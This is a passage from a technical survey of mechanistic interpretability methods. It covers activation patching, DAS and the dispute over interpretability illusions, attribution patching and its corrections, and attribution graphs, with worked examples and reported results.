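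They also caution against patching several layers at once and attributing the effect to the middle one. When they patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing the weights there should be a good way to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

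To locate each fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject, such as "Paris", restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes an MLP block's output weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

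At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the tracing effect had a slight negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the only reason. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

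These results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the information normally is, because an edit in one layer may override what the model retrieves in others. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. The same is true of a patch that researchers have optimised to change the output.

### Patching one direction with DAS

Replacing a head's whole activation changes everything it encodes. To test a narrower claim, researchers can patch along a single direction v, a vector of length 1:

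patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

The target is the activation being changed, and the source is the activation from the other run. The patched activation matches the source along the direction v and the target in every perpendicular direction. The same method works for a subspace with several dimensions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for such a direction. Researchers begin with a hypothesis, for example that the model stores a variable for whether the subject's name came first or second. For each pair of sentences, the hypothesis predicts the model's output if this variable took its value from the source. DAS then adjusts v by gradient descent, without changing the model, until patching along v produces the predicted outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches on new pairs that produce the predicted output. Researchers use such scores to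 judge whether a simpler causal model describes the network, an approach known as causal abstraction.

DAS can find information spread across many neurons, which patching one neuron at a time would miss. But training selects the direction v only for producing the right outputs, whether or not the model normally uses v to produce them.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units and the output are

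h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h2 + h3

so y always equals x. The first unit copies x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the target input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 from the source into the target gives activations (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5.

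Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores h3 entirely. The source's value along v is 5/√2 and the target's is 1/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output we got by patching h3, although h3 is still 1. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from h1, which can't affect the output, and copied part of it into h2, which can. Patching h1 alone or h2 alone would leave the output at 1.

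A transformer's MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each block maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They searched in the layer-8 MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

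| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend, and removing it made little difference. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. After Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, DAS could find a more powerful direction in it.

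The residual stream result shows that DAS can also find a direction the model uses. The DAS direction there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is a safer place to search, because everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

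They also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' findings. A ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in an MLP block. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's editing score dropped below 0.001. ROME may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in layers where the model doesn't store the fact.

### Is it really an illusion?

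DAS's developers disputed this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test because it can reject the correct direction.

Their example is h3 in the same network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along only the second part gives an output of 1.8, far short of 5. This test would therefore make h3 look like an illusion, even though it is the one unit that really carries x.

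This calculation uses a vector about 0.45 long, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives exactly 5, so it passes the test. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the test fail more badly. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. With a single output, the test can't distinguish between directions that affect the output. It is more informative for an MLP block with 768 outputs.

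Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the toy network artificial, because we could rotate its hidden units to make the misleading direction the one that carries x. The example shows that such patches are possible but doesn't establish how to interpret them in a real model.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that nothing prevents a model's activations from extending into directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may be partly disconnected. In their view, Makelov and colleagues found a fact about the geometry of representations, and this shouldn't be called an illusion.

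Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 unconvincing. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift large for a single component, since a few such components together could reverse the answer. On a separate factual task, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to return the source's answer.

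When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, its accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block, so the two groups largely agree about where the model represents the order of the names. The −8% in the table is the best evidence of what the model normally does. Swapping in the whole MLP activation from the other sentence did not move the output towards the other name, so the 46.7% shift can't be the block's normal contribution.

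### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) cannot occur in a normal run of the toy network, where h2 is always 0. Grant and colleagues found that off-distribution activations are common in practice, but argue that many are harmless.

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two units. The activations (2, 1) and (3, 0) both sum to 3, so a patch that changes (2, 1) to (3, 0) can't affect later layers, even if the model never normally reaches that state. A patch that raises a value from 2 to 20, outside its normal range, is also harmless if later layers depend only on whether the value is positive.

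A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' example, or changes some behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. How the patch works may not matter for controlling a model, but it does matter for explaining the model's normal behaviour. Likewise, the change from (2, 1) to (3, 0) doesn't affect a claim about the sum, but it would matter for a claim about what each unit contributes.

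As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures from normal activations without lowering accuracy. But the penalty applies to harmless and harmful departures alike, so researchers can't use it to tell which kind they had.

### Planting hidden pathways

To separate the two kinds, researchers need cases where they know which patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

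a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b above the highest value of u · x on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent in every normal run on those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. It switches on only if an intervention pushes u · x past the threshold. By switching the pathways off and repeating an intervention, Liu and Chen could see whether its success had depended on them.

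The experiments comprised 1,405,500 interventions. The gender task was to continue prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and the agreement task was to choose a singular or plural verb. Three types of pathway were detectable because they pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The fourth type, "in-range", spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was abnormal.

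Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the altered models. The table shows the percentage of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference. The ranges cover the three detectable types.

| Model | Gender, detectable | Gender, in-range | Agreement, detectable | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 16.5% | 0.2–7% | 6.7% |
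| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 15.9% | 17–26% | 17.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 5.7% | 46–47% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 24.9% | 47–76% | 38.2% |

On the gender task, DAS mostly found the planted route, so a high success rate was little evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun. For detectable pathways, the shares were lower on the agreement task, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong. We can't infer from these figures how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen designed theirs to have large effects once active.

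Liu and Chen tested whether misleading patches can be detected by how far the patched activation is from normal ones. They applied two standard distance measures to successful interventions of all kinds, including DAS, and used AUROC to score how well each measure picked out the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones, possibly because a small change to the activation can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the natural mechanism often takes a larger one.

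Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen's own method forces each later neuron back into its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for detectable pathways, partly because it is designed to detect the kind of abnormality those pathways produce. For in-range pathways, its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

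DAS can also be trained to avoid abnormal activity. On GPT-2 Small's gender task, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for pushing later layers away from their normal activations. This cut the share of successes that ran mainly through detectable pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, nearly all of its remaining successes used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

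They then looked for the same warning signs in unmodified models. They counted a success as relying on detectably abnormal activity if forcing neurons back into range removed more than a typical logit difference. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions met this criterion. In Pythia-6.9B, they also prevented DAS from using its usual direction or the main direction of variation in the activations. It still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes relied on detectably abnormal activity. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the few directions they excluded.

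In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, standard interventions raised no alarms, but a similarly restricted DAS did in 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender. In those cases, DAS pushed neurons the model normally uses outside their usual range. Nobody planted these pathways, so there is no switch to confirm whether the patches worked for the wrong reason. Later layers may also respond to the correction itself, a form of self-repair that would make the abnormal activity look more important than it was.

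The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about pathways that this check can detect. In the altered models, the check flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on detectable pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on in-range ones. Comparing whole patterns of activity with normal patterns raised the AUROC for in-range pathways to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On Qwen's gender task, no method was reliably better than chance.

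## Can fast gradient estimates replace activation swaps?

Activation patching measures the effect of a swap exactly, but every swap requires another run of the model. Testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on one pair of sentences takes 144 runs, which is manageable. But GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024), so testing each of them on 1,000 pairs would take over 32 million runs. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, a single prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

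Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes using gradients to estimate the effects of activation swaps instead of performing each swap. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Researchers often use these estimates to choose which components to include in a circuit, so a large error can lead them to choose the wrong ones.

### Gradient times change in activation

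Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one activation, a, with everything else about the input fixed. A swap changes a by some amount δ. A Taylor expansion splits the effect into a series of terms:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a) δ + ½ M″(a) δ² + higher-order terms

M′(a) is the gradient, and M″(a) is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

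estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

If the activation is a vector, we multiply each entry's change by its gradient and add up the results. We get the changes from the two runs and the gradients from the backward pass.

Suppose M(a) = a², and a swap changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative of a² is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes up the difference.

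The estimate also depends on where we take the gradient. If the swap goes from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. The average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct effect, 4 × (−2) = −8. Integrated gradients applies the same averaging to inputs.

Even a perfect estimate would share the limits of activation patching. In the toy network's x = 1 run, for example, it would still give h1 a score of 0.

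### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

If attribution patching scores a component too high, researchers can catch the error by patching that component. A score that is too low is harder to notice, because the component never reaches the shortlist for patching. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these misses.

Saturated attention is one case where gradient estimates can fail. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from each position it can attend to (the keys). Suppose it can attend to two positions, and one has a raw score 8 higher than the other. The higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.9997. Small changes in its score barely change this weight, so the gradient is only about 0.0003. If a swap lowers that position's score by 10, the gradient predicts that its weight will fall by about 0.003.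 The weight actually falls by about 0.88, to 0.12.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Doing so for every query and key in the model takes less computation than running the model two more times.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects sometimes have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

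To reduce the risk that a component's direct and indirect effects cancel, researchers can repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect can't cancel the direct one. This makes the component less likely to drop off the shortlist, but the extra passes take more compute. The method helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

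Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP*. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and the repairs reduced the number further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

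Researchers have also proposed a check for components that remain undetected. They patch random groups of the low-scoring components and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the effect of any one of these components. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, so strong interactions can make it unreliable.

### Scoring connections

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to connections between components. Their method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in an earlier component's output by the gradient at a later component's input. It still needs only two runs and one backward pass.

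The gradient estimate also fails when the gradient is close to zero on the original input. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over five blends of the original and counterfactual inputs. Each blend changes the whole input, so five backward passes are enough to score every connection. But the other components change too, so the average may not equal the effect of swapping one connection while the rest stay fixed.

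They compared circuits from both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On subject-verb agreement, edge attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because it gave too low a score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which the model needs for this task. Averaging the gradients fixed the problem.

However, the averaged gradients did not fully replace real swaps. On the indirect object task, circuits chosen by exact patching scores quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8. When the gradient methods used the logit difference, the faithfulness of their circuits stopped improving at about 0.6.

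On a category-naming task, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", one version of the averaged-gradient method reached full faithfulness with 2,000 connections, while circuits based on exact scores did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the successful circuit may have left out important heads that make the right answer less likely, and leaving them out would raise its score.

### Overlap with a known circuit

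Researchers had often judged fast methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits found by hand in earlier studies. Edge attribution patching did well on this test, but Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits could still be unfaithful.

They also ran the circuit for one task on another, and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits for naming categories and for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

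The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks. It also matters which parts two circuits share, because leaving out the connection from the input to the first MLP block can stop a circuit from working while hardly changing its overlap with the correct one.

Overlap is still informative at the extremes. Across all pairs of tasks, its correlation with faithfulness was 0.86, because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely worked on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually did. At intermediate levels, pairs with the same overlap could differ greatly in faithfulness.

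### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which changes how the backward pass handles the nonlinear parts of a transformer. The method treats attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step as constants. The activation functions in MLP blocks multiply their input by a factor that depends on that input, and the method treats this factor as a constant too. It then multiplies the resulting coefficient, instead of the gradient, by the change in activation.

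The tests of relevance patching used 100 pairs of indirect object sentences and eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching takes no more passes through the model than attribution patching, but users have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

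These rules come from methods for dividing up an output among the parts that produced it, so they won't necessarily predict changes more accurately than a gradient does. For a² = a × a, holding one factor constant gives a coefficient of 1 at a = 1. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 2, gives an estimate of 2, further from the true effect of 8 than the gradient's estimate. The evidence for relevance patching is therefore its performance in tests on real models.

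### Agreement varies between models

A gradient estimate's accuracy on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the estimates had a correlation with exact patching of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for the robot-control model π0.5. When the researchers reversed directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero, at most 0.0013, while the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

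The paper suggests that nonlinear effects build up as a change passes through more layers, which would make estimates for early layers less accurate. That fits the results for π0.5 but doesn't explain why GR00T N1.7 was so much easier to estimate.

Even a correlation near 1 doesn't mean the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, as in the a² example, the correlation would be exactly 1. The estimates would then rank components correctly but understate how much each one changes the output.

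The choice of output measure may also matter. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used attribution patching to estimate how much ablating each of Pythia-70M's six layers would increase the model's loss, which is its prediction error on ordinary text. The estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with the true increases. McCann's explanation is that training brings a model close to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and noisy. This problem may be less severe for a logit difference, which training does not directly minimise.

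Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.98 in the same test, but McCann points out that this is almost guaranteed. Because of completeness, a component's score must equal the effect of ablating it, apart from the error of sampling the path at 32 points. Calculating 32 gradients for each component also takes more computation than ablating it.

### Errors from later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly helps identify which gradient estimates to distrust. In the models they measured, the curvature that caused the error was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

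Most of the error came from how the later parts of the network responded to the change. Zhang and Wang measure this by calculating the curvature of the final output with respect to the activation. They then define a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ M″(a) δ²| / |M′(a) δ|

This score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. A low score is good, despite the name. In the a² example both terms are 4, so the score is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate.

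In tests on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. The score is therefore better at ruling out large errors than at confirming them. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a tiny error is large relative to the effect.

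One head in GPT-2's indirect object circuit had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the cutoff. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects. The last column is for a method that splits the swap into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

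| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The corrections worked well for GPT-2 and Llama on the indirect object task. In Pythia-410M, the swap was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, even five corrections left most of the error. This is puzzling because the corrected estimate should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller.

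The amount of computation the method needs is a bigger problem. The reliability score and the correction use the same second-order term, so researchers who have the score can correct the estimate without further computation. But by Zhang and Wang's count, one correction takes two backward passes for each head on each prompt. Patching the head takes one forward run and gives the exact effect, so the correction seems to save little computation over the patching it is supposed to replace.

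### Correcting estimates with a few exact swaps

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the extra computation for real activation swaps instead. Each swap measures the true effect of one component, which shows how wrong its estimate was. If the estimates for other components are wrong in a similar way, researchers can correct them without swapping those components too.

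On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign. Suppose exact swaps show that five estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The median error is 0.03, so we add 0.03 to every estimate we haven't checked. The median keeps the 0.90 error from distorting the correction. Zhang and colleagues use their remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimates.

For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The improvement is modest, but the method requires no data from other prompts.

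The gains were larger for average effects over many prompts, because attribution patching tends to misjudge a given component in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues measured the method's errors for attention heads on a few prompts in two Qwen models, then used each head's typical error to correct its average for new prompts. On factual questions, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. They estimate that the method saves more computation than the initial measurements require within a few thousand prompts.

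Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. A circuit test ablates many components at once, so its result also depends on how they interact.

### Scores that change with the data

Researchers usually average each component's scores over a set of sentences and keep the components with the highest averages. If the scores vary a lot from sentence to sentence, a different set could produce a different circuit.

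Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the exact effects vary in GPT-2 Small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. This variation is real, because a connection can matter more for some sentences than for others. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise.

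They then drew 100 new datasets at random from each original one, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit with the averaged-gradient method. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they paraphrased the prompts or generated fresh datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under random resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

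Changing the method had an even larger effect in some cases. For a version of Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect object task, one method's circuit had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But these circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, so replacing a few could change the overlap a lot. They also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of the methods had found a good circuit.

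Some of the instability may be avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a method whose circuits were about as faithful as those from averaged gradients and at least as stable under resampling. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits in the same model. A dataset that mixes templates may produce an unstable circuit because it combines several mechanisms, even if every score is accurate.

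### Attribution graphs

Another way to avoid errors from curvature is to build a substitute for the model in which the relevant steps are linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this by replacing a model's MLP blocks with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the activation it is given. In this version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

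The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, we can't assume that the replacement works the same way as the original when their predictions differ on half of these prompts.

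Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it was trained to reproduce, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted replacement then exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt.

It also makes attribution simple. The total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms:

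contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting the two

An earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to a later feature. This value is exact because the path between the two features is linear. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output.

In one example, the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by writing "DAG" after the given letter "N". The graph contained separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

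A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which people then have to group and label.

The arithmetic in the graph is exact only for the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation because it matches the original model at one point but may respond differently when something changes. To test this, they change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results were "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. These results support the main paths in the graphs more than the exact numbers on the arrows.

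Other researchers can now run such tests. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for producing the graphs, which it said partly reveal a model's steps. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The graphs leave out some of the model's computation. No arrows lead into the error terms, so the graphs can't show where those terms come from. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the acronym example, "National" seemed to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. For the store sentence, a graph would likewise omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend.

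## Is there only one correct explanation to find?

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data leave only one possible value for it. Suppose y = (a + b)x and the data show that y = 5x. The sum a + b is identifiable because it must be 5, but a and b individually are not, because 2 and 3 fit the data as well as 1 and 4 do. More data of the same kind would not help.

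In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about explanations of neural networks. If we fix the behaviour to explain and the standard an explanation must meet, does only one explanation meet it?

A mechanistic explanation must describe what algorithm a network uses and where the network carries it out. Researchers can look for either one first. In the circuit-first approach, they find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its components do, as Wang and colleagues did for the store sentence. In the algorithm-first approach, they propose an algorithm and then search the activations for its variables, as in DAS.

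### Testing an algorithm against a network

The algorithm-first approach relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that matching changes always have matching effects. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with interchange interventions, which patch the network's activations and the algorithm's variables in parallel.

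Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get a partial sum S, then adds the third. The algorithm turns [1, 3, 5] into 9 and [4, 5, 6] into 15. S is 9 in the second run, so if we insert that value into the first run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. We then copy the network activations that supposedly represent S from the second run into the first and check whether the network also outputs 14.

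As with DAS, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), here the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match.

Suppose the network has two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x3, and outputs their sum. Swapping h1 gives the predicted output for this pair, 14, and for every other pair, so IIA is 1.

A rival hypothesis is that the network adds the last two numbers first. For the same pair, it predicts 1 + 11 = 12. If the second input were [5, 4, 6] instead of [4, 5, 6], it would predict 1 + 10 = 11. But the hidden units would have the same values, 9 and 6, for either input, so the swap can't produce both 12 and 11. The test therefore rules out the rival, even though both algorithms give the same answer to every ordinary sum.

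A second network keeps the three numbers in separate units and adds them all in one step. Swapping the first two units together gives 14, and swapping the last two together gives 12. Both hypotheses have an IIA of 1 for this network, although it never calculates either partial sum separately.

A variable can also be spread over several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that checks whether x1 equals x2, whether x3 equals x4, and whether those two answers agree. Two of its units hold max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). These values are equal only when x1 = x2, so the two units together represent the first answer, although neither does alone.

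### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The circuit-first approach tested each possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that got every answer right. The next step was to try to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

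The algorithm-first test covered only two algorithms on this network. Both aligned perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with an IIA of 1.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list the labels for one circuit in another XOR network, and some of its 24 interpretations are closely related. For example, one neuron counts as a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the cutoff between 0 and 1 is −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) if the cutoff is 0.321. The neuron therefore has at least three levels of activation, depending on how many inputs are 1. The search allowed only two-valued labels, but a single three-valued label would cover both readings.

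Other labels differ only in situations that never arise. A later neuron in the same circuit can be labeled "NAND or NOR" or a copy of NAND. The two labels differ only if NAND is 0 while NOR is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

In the same network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR aligned perfectly. Two of these are the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and the other two add a redundant step. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons could serve as the formula's OR gate.

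The next experiments varied the network and its training:

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 units each | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| The network learns up to four gates at once instead of one | Fewer | Fewer |
| Training inputs include random noise | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change (9.86 and 9.89) |
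| Some inputs are much more common than others in training | More | No significant change |
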